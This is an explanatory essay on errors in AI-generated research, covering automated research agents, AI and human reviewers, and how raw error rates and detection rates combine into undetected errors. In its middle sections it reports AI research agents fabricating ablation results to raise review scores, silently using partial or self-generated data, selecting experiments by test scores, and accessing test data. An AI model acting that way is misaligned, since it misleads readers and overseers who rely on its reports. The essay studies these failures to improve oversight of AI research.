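# Error frequency and error detectability in AI-generated research

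## AI-written research, its reviewers and the meaning of slop

AI systems now produce scientific papers in large numbers, and both people and other AI systems review them. The number of mistakes reviewers find depends on how many the papers contain and how easy they are to detect. If reviewers find fewer mistakes in newer papers, the papers may have improved, the remaining mistakes may be harder to find, or both.

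### What AI systems do in research

AI-generated research varies in how much of the work the AI does. At one end, a scientist uses a language model to search the literature, write code or tidy prose, and takes responsibility for the result. At the other, an agent (a language model connected to tools and run in a loop) carries out the whole study. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) divides research into four stages: forming a hypothesis, running experiments, writing the paper and reviewing it. Systems differ in how many of these stages they complete without a person. Two of the systems the paper lists, Carl and Zochi, stop at three checkpoints so that human experts can verify the output.

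The best-known system that covers all four stages is The AI Scientist, first released in 2024. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A user names a subfield of machine learning, and the system lists ideas, each with a title, a rationale and an experimental plan. It searches the literature and discards ideas that are too close to published work. It then writes code and runs experiments. It starts with a rough baseline, tunes it, tests the main idea and then runs ablations, which remove or vary one component at a time to see how much each contributes. In its most autonomous form, it tries many versions of the code and carries the best one into the next stage. It keeps notes throughout, fills in a conference template section by section, and passes the finished paper to an automated reviewer.

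In 2025 the team submitted three of these papers to a workshop, a smaller and less selective meeting attached to a major machine-learning conference. One received an average score of 6.33 out of 10, above the acceptance threshold, and the team withdrew it as agreed beforehand. People had picked the most promising ideas and drafts.

Newer systems leave out that selection. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) gave an agent a one- or two-sentence description of its research area (societal problems that open data can illuminate) and left the rest to it. In each run, the agent wrote at least fifteen candidate questions, screened them for known faults, received criticism from another model, chose one question, did the study on a laptop and wrote it up. A model from a different developer then reran the study and reviewed it, and the agent revised the paper. The first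 drafts took 6.5 to 11.7 working hours. All five runs produced a finished paper, and Fujimura published every one.

AI agents can also produce research faster than one person can check it. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) told groups of ordinary commercial coding agents to make progress in several fields and not to stop. Within weeks, the agents had produced material for 45 potential papers in optimization theory and physical science, including 22 complete drafts, on subscriptions costing 800 dollars a month. Gusev and Bernal Neira roughly estimated that one person would need more than seven months to check all of it, along with eight proposed laboratory programs. They had read only part of the material so far and found no major scientific error in that part.

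### Who checks the work

An author is normally the first person to check a paper. Publishing relies on the assumption that whoever signs a paper has checked it and will answer for it. Gusev and Bernal Neira argue that this first check is lost once one person can generate more than they can read.

In peer review, editors or conference organizers send the manuscript to specialists, who judge whether the work is sound, original and important enough to publish. The verdict combines these judgments, so a paper may be rejected even if no one found an error, or accepted even though it contains one. Reviewers mostly work from the manuscript and seldom rerun the computations, which could take them days or weeks.

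Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) note in *FLAWS* that AAAI 2026, a large AI conference, added reviews written by language models to those of its human experts. The AI Scientist's reviewer generates five reviews of a paper, then weighs them in a sixth assessment to reach a decision. Yamada and colleagues compared its decisions with those of real conferences. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on accepted and rejected papers, was 69% for older papers and 66% for papers too recent to have been in its training data. The comparable figure for human reviewers was 66%. These figures measure agreement with committees about what to accept, not how many errors the reviewer finds, so a model could score well while overlooking most mistakes.

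Some AI reviewers have access to more than the manuscript. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. One of the scientists credited an AI reviewer with finding a computational bias in the code that nobody could have found from the manuscript alone. Fujimura's reviewer had the full records of each run and reproduced the numbers in every first draft.

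Replication means repeating a study to see whether its result returns. A weak form is to rerun the same code on the same data, which confirms that the code produced the reported figures but also repeats any mistake in it. Using new data or an independently written program is a harder test, and published human research often fails it. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite large projects that reproduced 36% of the results they tested in psychology and 61% in experimental economics. A failed replication doesn't prove that the original study contained an error, since chance and changed conditions can also make a replication fail.

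Mathematics has a stricter tool in proof assistants such as Lean, where the author writes a proof as code and a small program checks that each step follows from the last. Readers don't have to trust whoever wrote the proof, so the method suits proofs written by AI. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that OpenAI used about ten thousand agents to prove in 88 hours that the equations of fluid flow can break down when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. Writing the proof in Lean and checking it took another 17 hours.

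Lean cannot check whether the formal statement means what the paper claims. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe a case in which Lean accepted a statement from kinetic theory, but a human reader noticed that it held only trivially, because a class of objects it referred to contained only the zero function.

### What counts as a serious error

A serious error is one whose correction changes a main conclusion of the paper. Medical journals make a similar distinction. *Corrections and Version Control*, guidance from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), calls for a published correction when a mistake leaves the direction and implications of the results unchanged, even if there are wrong figures throughout the article. Errors that invalidate the results and conclusions may require retraction. The guidance does not count matters of debate as errors.

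The share of papers counted as flawed depends heavily on which mistakes are included. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) ran an AI checker over 2,500 published machine-learning papers, most of them from before AI systems could write one. They told it to look only for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculations, and to ignore novelty, importance and writing quality. It flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of the papers, but potentially "substantive" mistakes in only 24% to 36%, depending on the venue.

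"Substantive" is a looser category than "serious". Bianchi and colleagues include among substantive errors those that could confuse a typical reader in a way that is not obvious. One of their examples is a paper that overstated the size of a dataset a hundredfold, which would be a serious error only if a main conclusion depended on the size. The checker and human experts graded some mistakes differently. Of the 263 mistakes that the experts confirmed, the checker marked 76 as substantive and the experts marked 86, with 62 marked by both.

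Many complaints about papers concern flaws that don't make the conclusion false, such as clumsy prose, a trivial question, a missing citation or a finding that everyone already knew. These flaws can still be good reasons to reject a paper. Xi and colleagues similarly separate errors that invalidate a paper's claims from limitations, such as an incomplete literature review, that only weaken the paper.

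AI research systems have already made several kinds of mistake that can affect a main conclusion, the most familiar being a coding bug. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes a system that tries to improve on an existing paper, in this case a method for telling images of known categories from images of unfamiliar ones. Its code repeatedly rescaled the scores within each batch of images. Batches in that field conventionally contain only known categories or only unfamiliar ones, so the rescaling used information about the right answer and produced a false gain in performance.

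Leaked test data has a similar effect. A machine-learning experiment trains a model on one set of examples and tests it on another, and if the sets overlap, the model can score well by memorizing answers. The workshop paper that passed review in 2025 had this fault. *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) reports that the team inspected the code itself and found an overlap of about 57% between the training and test sets. In the two reviews the team printed, the reviewers asked for a clearer rationale and wider experiments but did not mention the overlap. The workshop paper had reported that a training technique failed to improve generalization (performance on unseen examples), and the team thought the overlap could significantly affect the reliability of the results. The error is serious if the conclusion changes once the overlap is removed.

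When an AI reviewer complained that Jr. AI Scientist's ablation studies were inadequate, the writing agent often made up results for ablations that nobody had run, and the review score went up. Readers can't reliably detect this from the manuscript alone, so someone has to check the files of experimental results.

A paper can also mislead by omission. Luo and colleagues gave two research systems a classification task with fixed datasets, and both sometimes used only part of the data, or generated their own, without saying so in the paper. A reader would assume the reported score was for the full test. In one of Fujimura's runs, the draft's abstract led with the largest of four estimates and omitted planned conditions that had given different results.

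A paper can draw the wrong conclusion from correct numbers. Another of Fujimura's agents tested whether satellite embeddings, which are numerical summaries of satellite imagery, help to match wetlands with similar water patterns. In a planned control, it shuffled the embeddings so that they carried no real information, and the shuffled embeddings changed the result as much as the real ones. The draft's abstract presented the improvement anyway. Rerunning the study reproduced the paper exactly, so checking the arithmetic would not have revealed the problem. The reviewer found it by comparing the claim with the controls, and the agent then rewrote its main result to say that it had not established that the embeddings helped.

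### Two meanings of "slop"

Merriam-Webster made "slop" its word of the year for 2025. Fortune's *The word of the year is slop, Merriam-Webster says* (2025) quotes the dictionary's definition as "digital content of low quality", usually produced in quantity with AI. Fortune's examples are creepy, zany and demonstrably fake. Slop in this everyday sense is recognizable, so readers who know the signs can skip it. In research, the signs would be padded prose, references to nonexistent papers, or figures that show nothing.

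The other use of "slop" includes work whose faults go unnoticed. Writers on AI safety often use the word for an answer that looks right at first glance but fails on close reading, such as a proof that tacitly assumes its conclusion. The general press has moved some way toward this use. Axios, in *"Slop" to the top* (2025), remarked that AI slop had become harder to spot. Slop that cannot be spotted at all is close to a contradiction in the everyday sense of the word, but in the wider sense the remark is a warning that faults are becoming harder to notice. Two people who agree about the quality of every paper can therefore still disagree about whether slop is disappearing, because they define it differently.

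Neither meaning of "slop" corresponds to error. Fujimura had two further AI models review the five final papers, and on a five-point scale they gave average marks of 4.4 and 3.8 for correctness, 3.0 and 2.2 for novelty, and 2.3 and 2.0 for clarity. In 19 of the 20 reviews, they judged the main answer partly predictable from the study's design. The reviewers saw only the papers, so the high marks for correctness do not establish that the papers are free of error. Taken together, the reviews describe work that is dull and hard to read but not evidently wrong. Thousands of such papers would be slop by the dictionary's definition even if all of them were correct.

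The reverse case is a polished paper with a false conclusion. Jr. AI Scientist describes choosing, from one set of candidate papers, a version that an automated reviewer had scored at 6. Other versions had scored 6.25 and 6.50, but a close reading found more invented figures and claims in them. A reader who screened for slop by looking for poor presentation would have had little reason to flag either.

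### How often work is wrong, and how often anyone notices

For a body of research, the proofreader's two unknowns are the raw error rate, which is the share of papers that contain a serious error before review, and the detection rate, which is the share of those papers in which review catches the error. A better author model (the AI system that produces the work) can lower the raw error rate. The detection rate depends on the errors, the reviewer and what the reviewer gets to see. The wetland draft's reviewer found the false claim because the records of the controls were available. A reviewer with only the abstract would have missed it, and the draft would be counted as a paper with no error found.

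## How raw errors and detection combine into undetected errors

Suppose reviewers check 100 papers, 40 of which contain a serious error, and catch the error in 32 of those 40. The raw error rate, e, is 40%, and the detection rate, d, is 32/40, or 80%. If the reviewers never flag a sound paper, the 100 papers divide as follows.

| | Reviewers flag it | Reviewers pass it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
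| Paper contains a serious error | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Paper is sound | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Total | 32 | 68 | 100 |

The caught error rate is the share of all reviewed papers in which reviewers find an error. It equals e × d, here 0.40 × 0.80 = 32%. The undetected error rate, u, is the share of all reviewed papers with a serious error that nobody caught. Reviewers miss an error with probability 1 − d, the miss rate, so:

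u = e × (1 − d)

In the example, the undetected error rate u is 0.40 × 0.20 = 8%. The caught and undetected rates add up to the raw error rate e, because reviewers either catch an error or miss it. This calculation treats each paper as having at most one serious error. If a paper has two and reviewers find only one, the paper counts as caught even though one error remains.

The same formula appears elsewhere under other names. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) derives it for office work that an AI drafts and a person checks. Machine-learning papers such as *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) call d the "true negative rate", because a wrong answer is the negative case. Doctors call the equivalent figure sensitivity, the share of sick patients whom a test identifies. Medical textbooks usually treat sensitivity as stable when a disease becomes rarer, as *Foundational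 Statistical Principles in Medical Research* explains. If d were stable in the same way, halving the raw error rate would always halve the undetected error rate. A lower raw error rate can fail to reduce the undetected error rate only if d falls too.

### Two cases with fewer raw errors

Suppose a better author model replaces the old one. If the raw error rate falls from 40% to 10% while the share of errors detected falls from 80% to 20%, the rate of undetected errors stays at 8%. If the raw error rate falls only to 20% and the share detected falls to 30%, the rate of undetected errors rises from 8% to 14%.

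| | Before | Flat case | Rising case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw error rate, e | 40% | 10% | 20% |
| Detection rate, d | 80% | 20% | 30% |
| Caught error rate, e × d | 32% | 2% | 6% |
| Undetected error rate, u | 8% | 8% | 14% |

In both cases, the research looks much better to reviewers because they catch over 80% fewer errors, but the number of undetected errors stays level or nearly doubles. These numbers are invented, but real detection rates do vary this much. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) found detection rates for planted errors from under 3% to about 84%, depending on the reviewer and the kind of error.

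The flat case can arise without any single error becoming harder to find. Suppose reviewers always catch 32 of the original 40 errors and never catch the other 8. If the new author model avoids 30 of the easy errors, 2 easy and 8 hard errors remain. The detection rate falls from 80% to 20% only because the mix has changed. Avoiding easy errors can't explain the rising case, in which 14 errors get past review instead of 8. Either the new model makes kinds of errors that the old one didn't, or reviewers have become worse at finding the same ones.

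The mix also determines how much a second reviewer adds. Two reviewers who each miss 20% of errors independently will together miss 4%, but if both miss the same 8 papers, the second adds nothing. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) models this by giving each error its own chance of slipping through, so errors with a chance close to one pass every check. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) derives the resulting minimum undetected error rate, which is the raw error rate times the share of errors that no reviewer of a given kind can see. In the flat case with that mix, the minimum is 10% × 80%, or 8%, no matter how many such reviewers an editor adds. Getting below it requires a different kind of check, such as one that uses new evidence or tools.

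Reviewers can also produce a flat case by rationing their effort. In Lijo's model, a worker checks an AI draft, and an error that is present takes κ minutes to find on average. The chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − exp(−V/κ). Each catch saves S minutes, the cost of dealing with the error later minus the cost of fixing it now. At any point during the check, the chance that an error is present and still unfound is u. One more minute of checking therefore saves u × S/κ minutes on average, and the worker should stop when that saving drops to one minute. This happens when:

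u = κ/S

As long as checking is worth the time, the AI's raw error rate doesn't affect how many errors go undetected. In Lijo's example, an error takes 5 minutes to find and catching it saves 590 minutes, so the worker lets an error through in about 0.85% of all drafts, whether the AI gets 40% of them wrong or 10%. The better AI only reduces checking time, from about 19 minutes to 12. Once the raw error rate is below 0.85%, checking is no longer worth the time, and every remaining error gets through.

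Lijo tested some of the model's predictions on an AI reviewer that checked financial figures. The reviewer's checking varied less smoothly than the model predicted, since it nearly always looked up either every figure or none. No error survived a full check, so the constant rate of 0.85% remains a theoretical result. The test did show that a mistaken belief about e can lower d. Thirty percent of the drafts contained a wrong figure, and the reviewer caught them all when it knew this rate. When Lijo told it that the rate was 3%, it usually skipped the check, so detection on the same drafts fell from 100% to 25% and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure.

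### When undetected errors can rise

Since u is the product of e and the miss rate, it rises only if the miss rate grows by a larger factor than e shrinks. In the flat case, the miss rate goes from 20% to 80% and e shrinks by the same factor of 4, so u does not change. In the rising case, the miss rate grows by a factor of 3.5 while e only halves. Undetected errors therefore grow by a factor of 3.5 ÷ 2 = 1.75, from 8% to 14%.

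When detection is high, a small drop in it can cause a large proportional rise in the miss rate. If detection falls from 98% to 96%, the miss rate doubles from 2% to 4%, and raw errors must halve to keep undetected errors from rising. A larger drop in detection, from 30% to 20%, raises the miss rate only from 70% to 80%, so cutting raw errors by one-eighth is enough.

This effect has a limit. Reviewers can't miss more errors than the papers contain, so u can never exceed e. In the example, u started at 8%. Once e falls below 8%, u must be lower than it was at the start, even if reviewers catch nothing.

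From any starting point, u must fall once raw errors have dropped by more than the original detection rate. With d at 80%, that means a drop of more than 80%, such as from 40% to below 8%. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) reports a test with 100 errors planted in psychology papers, in which the best single system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. If planted errors are as easy to find as real ones, users of the worst system could be sure of fewer undetected errors once raw errors had fallen by more than 30%, while users of the best system would need a fall of more than 71%.

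A version of this problem arises in lot acceptance sampling, where a factory inspector tests a few items from each batch. If the sample has too many defects, staff check the whole batch and replace every bad item. Otherwise the batch ships with only the sample tested. *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?*, a handbook page from the US standards agency NIST, describes how the defect rate after inspection depends on the incoming rate. The rate after inspection is zero when no incoming items are defective. It is also zero when all of them are, because staff then check every batch and replace every item. It peaks somewhere in between.

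Suppose items arrive in batches of 1,000, and a batch passes only if all ten items in a sample are good. If 40% of incoming items are defective, fewer than 1% of batches pass, and only about 0.24% of shipped items are bad. If the supplier improves to 10%, about 35% of batches pass, and the share of bad items shipped rises to about 3.5%. At 1% incoming defects, that share falls to about 0.9%, because it cannot exceed the incoming rate. An editor who spot-checks an author model's papers and accepts the rest whenever the sample is clean could see the same rise and fall in undetected errors as the model improves.

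### Why caught errors are a poor guide

Reviewers know how many errors they caught, and it is tempting to read the undetected errors off that number. Dividing one formula by the other gives the exact relation:

u = caught error rate × (1 − d)/d

If d stays constant, undetected errors are proportional to caught ones, and the caught error rate is a good indicator of progress. If d changes, the caught error rate can be badly misleading. In the flat case, reviewers catch errors in 2% of papers. An observer who assumes that they still catch 80% of errors would conclude that e is 2.5% and u is 0.5%, but u is actually 8%, sixteen times as high.

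People have made this mistake in the opposite direction with retractions. Fanelli (2013), in *Why Growing Retractions Are (Mostly) a Good Sign*, found that retractions as a share of published records had grown by about 20% a year since 1980. Many commentators took this as evidence of growing misconduct. But ordinary corrections had not become more common, although sloppier research should have produced more of them. The number of journals that retracted papers had risen sharply, while the number of retractions per retracting journal had barely changed. Fanelli concludes that editors and scientists had most likely become better at finding and removing bad papers, which would mean that e × d rose because d did.

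Software testing has the same problem, but the errors that testers miss are often found later. *Software Metrics and Risk* (Fenton and Neil, 1999) describes data on the modules of a very large software system. Modules in which testers found many faults before release tended to show few afterwards, and the modules with the most faults after release had shown none before it. This happened because some modules got much more testing than others. Judging the modules by faults found in testing would therefore have made the safest ones look the worst. Faults found after release are also an imperfect measure, because a module that nobody runs shows no faults however many it contains. A wrong paper that nobody reads or builds on can stay uncorrected for the same reason.

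*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) compares an AI checker's estimate of the error rate with the true rate. A small model answered school mathematics problems, and another model checked each answer and replaced those it rejected. The researchers knew the right answers but hid them from the checker. They then retrained the small model on the corrections, which made it worse. The checker's estimate was that about 3% of delivered answers were wrong at every stage, while the true figure ranged from 14% to 32%. These results come from a single training run, so the exact figures could differ in another.

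Real reviewers sometimes flag sound papers, which the examples so far have ignored. When Bianchi and colleagues had experts examine 316 mistakes that their AI checker had flagged, the experts confirmed 83% of them. The false alarm rate, f, is the share of sound papers that reviewers wrongly flag, and the share of all papers that reviewers flag is e × d + (1 − e) × f. Suppose f is 10% in the flat case. Reviewers flag 38 papers before the change, 32 of them correctly, and 11 afterwards, only 2 of them correctly. Someone who counted flags without checking them would see a smaller drop than the real drop in caught errors, and would not know that most of the remaining flags are mistaken.

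### Rejected papers and repaired papers

The undetected error rate is a share of all reviewed papers. The rate among the papers that reach readers may differ, depending on what happens to the papers that reviewers flag.

If editors reject every flagged paper, readers see only the papers that passed. In the first table, 68 papers passed and 8 of them are wrong, so the error rate among accepted papers, r, is 8/68, or 11.8%. The general formula is:

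r = e(1 − d) / [e(1 − d) + (1 − e)(1 − f)]

The numerator of r is u, the wrong papers that pass, and the denominator is all papers that pass, wrong or sound. With no false alarms, r falls from 11.8% to 8.2% in the flat case, where 8 of the 98 accepted papers are wrong. In the rising case, r increases to 14.9%, with 14 wrong papers out of 94 accepted.

The flat case is therefore flat only in u. The literature has still improved for someone who picks up an accepted paper, since it contains more sound papers and no more wrong ones. The two measures can also move in opposite directions. If e falls from 40% to 20% and d from 80% to 50%, u rises from 8% to 10%, while r falls from 11.8% to 11.1%. Someone could accurately cite the rise in u against the new author model, or the fall in r in its favor.

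False alarms raise r because they remove sound papers from the accepted pool. With f at 20%, the starting value of r rises from 11.8% to 14.3%. If reviewers flag sound papers at a higher rate than wrong ones, r exceeds e, and readers would be better off with no review. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so the catch rates in that test are not enough to determine how reliable the accepted papers would be.

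Zhou and colleagues in effect measured r, but on mathematics problems rather than papers. They had models answer the problems and recorded what share of the answers accepted by a reviewer model were correct, which is 1 − r. Before review, the larger of two Gemma models was 10.3 percentage points more accurate than the smaller. Among the answers GPT-4o accepted, the gap was 2.5 points. The smaller model made more errors, but GPT-4o caught a larger share of them, so comparing the two by raw error rate would have overstated the difference to users.

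If authors instead repair every flagged paper and publish it, all 100 papers reach readers, and u is the rate readers face. It is 8% both before the change and in the flat case, and 14% in the rising case. False alarms waste authors' time but don't affect this figure as long as needless revisions do no damage.

Repairs can fail, however. Rajput and colleagues add a second term to the delivered error rate for rejected answers whose replacements are also wrong. Suppose a quarter of repairs leave the paper's main conclusion false. Before the change, 8 of the 32 repaired papers would still be wrong, and the delivered error rate would be 16%. In the flat case, half a paper per hundred would still be wrong after repair, for a total of 8.5%. When repairs are unreliable, avoiding errors in the first place reduces the delivered error rate by more than the simple formula for u predicts.

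Journals reject some flagged papers and send others back for revision, so the real rate depends on how many get each response. An author can also submit a rejected paper elsewhere, and a wrong paper that one journal caught may get past the next.

### Rates, numbers and harm

The number of undetected errors can grow even if their rate, u, stays constant. At u = 8%, a field that reviews 1,000 papers a year ends up with 80 undetected errors. If AI doubles the output to 2,000 papers, the number doubles to 160. The number can also grow when u falls. Suppose e falls to 4%, which limits u to at most half its earlier value, while the field's output triples to 3,000 papers. There could then be as many as 120 undetected errors, up from 80.

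The share of accepted papers that are wrong, r, matters most to people who use many papers at once. Suppose a review article relies on ten accepted papers whose errors are independent. If r is 11.8%, the chance that at least one of the ten is wrong is about 71%. If r is 8.2%, the chance is about 57%. If the literature grows and the review relies on twenty papers instead of ten, the chance rises to about 82%, even at the lower rate.

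Neither the rate nor the number of undetected errors measures harm, which depends on who acts on a paper's false conclusion. Eight errors that each waste a day of a reader's time do less harm than one that misdirects a laboratory for a year. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) gives an extreme example. If a safety assessment wrongly concludes that an AI system is safe, developers may deploy the system before anyone finds the mistake, and the result could be catastrophic. This could happen even if the undetected error rate were low.

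A rough estimate of total harm is the number of undetected errors times the average harm per error. That average is hard to obtain. *On the costs and profit of software defect prediction* (2019) found no general evidence on what software defects cost after release, only anecdotes that some are extremely expensive and others very cheap. It therefore uses a single average cost per project, to be estimated by someone in the organization. A single average also hides whether reviewers are better at catching serious errors or trivial ones. As a result, u overstates the remaining harm if reviewers catch most of the serious errors and understates it if they miss them.

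Lijo calculates how long an undetected error would have to take to fix before an AI tool was no longer worth using, which avoids having to choose an average. For a tool that saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors in every hundred tasks, the threshold is 18 ÷ 0.03 = 600 minutes. The tool is therefore worth using if a typical undetected error takes less than ten hours to fix. A laboratory might accept that tradeoff when using AI to draft exploratory notes, but should not when using it to set drug doses.

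Ordinary review records show only how many papers reviewers flagged. Answering most of the questions people ask about AI research also requires an independent estimate of e or d.

| Question | Quantity |
|---|---|
| Does the author model make fewer serious errors? | e |
| Are reviewers getting better at finding them? | d |
| How many papers will reviewers flag? | e × d + (1 − e) × f, times the number of papers reviewed |
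| What share of reviewed papers has an error that nobody caught? | u |
| How likely is a published paper to be wrong? | r if editors reject flagged papers, u if authors repair them successfully |
| How many undetected errors does a field produce? | u times the number of papers reviewed |
| How much damage will those errors do? | The number of undetected errors times the average harm of each |

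## What makes an error detectable

The detection rate, d, is an average over all the errors in a batch of papers, including some that reviewers are almost certain to catch and others they are almost certain to miss. The detectability of a single error is the chance that a given reviewer catches it with the evidence and time available, so it depends on more than the error itself. Reviewers who read the manuscript of the 2025 workshop paper missed the overlap between its training and test data, but the team found it by inspecting the code. Researchers can measure how much each factor matters by keeping the errors the same and changing the evidence, the reviewer or the time.

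### The same errors with more evidence

Luo and colleagues used the output of two AI research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist-v2, to test how evidence affects error detection. They looked for four faults: picking unsuitable benchmarks (standard datasets for comparing methods), leaking test data into training, misusing metrics, and reporting only the experiments with the best test scores. Because the systems might have seen any public task during training, the team invented one that involves sorting strings of colored shapes into two groups by a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth shape is red".

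Selective reporting can be impossible to detect from a finished paper. Both systems run several experiments and use an automated judgment to choose which to pursue or report. Luo and colleagues assembled sets of five experiments, ranked by their results on training and validation data, and then swapped the test scores so that the best experiment had the worst score. Before the swap, The AI Scientist-v2 never chose the bottom-ranked experiment. Afterwards it chose it 49% of the time, so its choice depended on the test scores. Someone who reads only the resulting paper sees one experiment with a good score and no sign of the other four.

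The team then gave an AI auditor 200 projects for each fault, half of them faulty. With only the paper, the auditor was right 51% of the time, about as often as a coin toss. With the logs and code as well, it was right 74% of the time. These figures come from the first version of the paper. Other researchers cite a later version with 53.7% and 81.5%, which would make the benefit of logs and code somewhat larger. The first version also gives the detection rate d and the false alarm rate f for each fault:

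| Fault | d, paper only | f, paper only | d, with logs and code | f, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable benchmarks | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Leaked test data | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Misused metrics | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Selective reporting | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| All four | 47% | 44% | 78% | 30% |

An auditor that flagged 47% of projects at random would have detection and false alarm rates of 47%. With only the paper, the real auditor did little better than that. It did worse on leaked data, which the team had created by changing the code so that the training set included the test set, and editing the logs to match. If the text of the paper stayed the same, nobody could have found the fault by reading it.

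Even with all the evidence, the auditor wrongly flagged 30% of sound projects. If 10% of the projects in a batch were faulty, fewer than one in four of its flags would be correct.

People also catch more errors when they can inspect the records of the research. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that saves every step of its work, and an audit agent that can search those records and rerun analyses. The proportion of reported findings that matched planted errors was nine times as high among people who used the audit agent as among people who had only the paper and code. The first group had both an AI assistant and more evidence, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed. The audit agents also exposed a real fault, in which the research system had gained access to test data while developing a model. The team went back to an earlier checkpoint,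 blocked that access and reran the affected research.

Some errors cannot be identified from the available evidence. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) had AI auditors read 110 defective programs that another model had written. Each program passed the tests its author could see but failed hidden ones. The first three families of auditor models missed 57 of the programs on every reading. Two AI raters later judged that for 44 of these, the written specification did not determine what the hidden tests required. If the raters are right, those 44 programs were wrong only by a standard the auditors were not shown.

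### The same errors with a different reviewer

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia and colleagues planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half from astrophysics and half from machine learning, and tested twelve AI reviewers. The errors were false claims about cited work, wrong numbers, wrong mathematics, and general problems such as an abstract that contradicts the body of the paper. Each type came in three grades, from subtle to blatant. A subtle mathematical error might flip the sign of a minor term, while a blatant one might make the units impossible.

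The team gave three leading models the same one-sentence request for a referee report. On the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 caught 60.5% of the errors, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 11.9%. Almost every reviewer caught blatant errors more often than subtle ones, but catch rates varied more by reviewer than by how blatant the error was. The strongest systems caught 57% to 73% of the subtle errors, while two small open-weight systems built for reviewing caught fewer than 5% of even the blatant ones.

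The same model can also be a good or a poor reviewer depending on its instructions and tools. The team ran Claude Opus 4.7 with a short request or with detailed instructions, and either alone or inside Claude Code, an agent that can run programs and fetch papers. On astrophysics it caught these shares of the errors:

| Setup for Claude Opus 4.7 | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All |
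|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short request, no tools | 9% | 56% | 33% | 49% | 37% |
| Short request, tools | 9% | 42% | 19% | 44% | 29% |
| Detailed instructions, no tools | 21% | 79% | 55% | 58% | 53% |
| Detailed instructions, tools | 27% | 91% | 71% | 56% | 61% |

Tools did not help the agent when it got the short request, because it only read the paper and replied. With detailed instructions, it wrote and ran 21 longer programs to check numbers and formulas, but it never fetched a cited paper, although it could have. Skepthical, a reviewer that Zubeldia and colleagues built themselves, has to fetch and read the cited papers. It caught 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics, and no other system caught more than 27%.

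Skepthical had no such lead in machine learning, where it caught 53% of the citation errors. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, given detailed instructions, each caught 58% without looking anything up. Zubeldia and colleagues suggest that the models already knew much of the machine-learning literature. More of the errors in that field could also be caught with general knowledge, such as crediting a well-known method to the wrong paper. A reviewer's knowledge of a field can therefore replace some of the missing evidence.

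A reviewer can also raise an objection and then decide that it doesn't matter. Dong's auditors graded each objection as blocking or advisory, and only blocking objections counted as catches. By that rule, a stronger model caught far fewer of the 110 defective programs in eight readings than the standard auditor, which caught 30%. When Dong counted every objection, the stronger model caught 59% and the standard auditor caught 35%. The stronger model also objected to more of the correct programs (34% against 19%), so part of its advantage came from objecting more often.

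Changing the auditor's instructions moves the same threshold. Dong added one sentence to the standard auditor's rules, telling it to look for what the visible tests didn't cover. The auditor then flagged 25 of 56 defective programs in a single reading, up from 10. In a separate test on scientific code, the auditor had been judging single steps of a larger program as if each were meant to solve the whole problem. After Dong rewrote the task to specify which step the auditor was reading, its false alarm rate fell from 69% to 36%, but its detection rate also fell from 88% to 73%.

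A detection rate therefore means little without a false alarm rate. Zubeldia and colleagues also ran their reviewers on unaltered copies of the papers, and had a panel of models and automatic checks judge the flags. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the flags were clearly false. Mathematical flags were false much more often, at 30% in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. These are shares of flags, whereas f is the share of sound papers that are falsely flagged. About three of the 106 flags that Skepthical raised on the 15 unaltered astrophysics papers were clearly false. If all 15 papers were sound, f would range from 7%, if the false flags all fell on one paper, to 20%, if they fell on three.

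The unaltered copies may also contain errors. Dong reviewed the flags on supposedly clean results and datasets and found that some pointed to real defects Dong had introduced by accident. Without that review, these correct findings by the auditor would have counted as false alarms.

### More time and repeated readings

In Lijo's model of checking, the chance of finding an error grows with every minute spent. An AI reviewer can use extra time by reasoning for longer or by reading the paper again, but neither helps reliably. In Litvak's test on psychology papers, GPT-5.5 caught 71 of 100 planted errors with high reasoning effort and 66 without, while GPT-5.4 caught 56 with it and 60 without. Litvak warns against drawing strong conclusions from differences of a few errors. Running the same model three times found no errors that the first run had missed.

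Repeated readings did catch more in Dong's study. The standard auditor caught 10.7% of the defective programs in one reading and 30.0% in eight, and the eighth reading still added about two percentage points. It also raised more false alarms with each reading, and after eight it had flagged 16% of the correct programs.

Those two detection rates also show that some defects were harder to detect than others. If every reading had the same independent 10.7% chance of catching each defect, eight readings would have caught 1 − 0.893⁸, or about 60% of them. They caught half that, so some defects must have been fairly easy for this auditor to find, and others nearly impossible even with repeated readings.

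Repetition can only help if the readings differ. Language models normally generate words with some randomness, which users can reduce. Dong's stronger model ran with randomness set to zero, and its verdict changed between readings on only 3 of the 110 programs.

### Missing information

Litvak put 100 errors in ten papers, ten in each. The models found nearly every error in a first batch, so Litvak made the test harder, partly by deleting text instead of altering it. One deletion removed a statistical transformation that a meta-analysis requires. Another removed the sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main measure.

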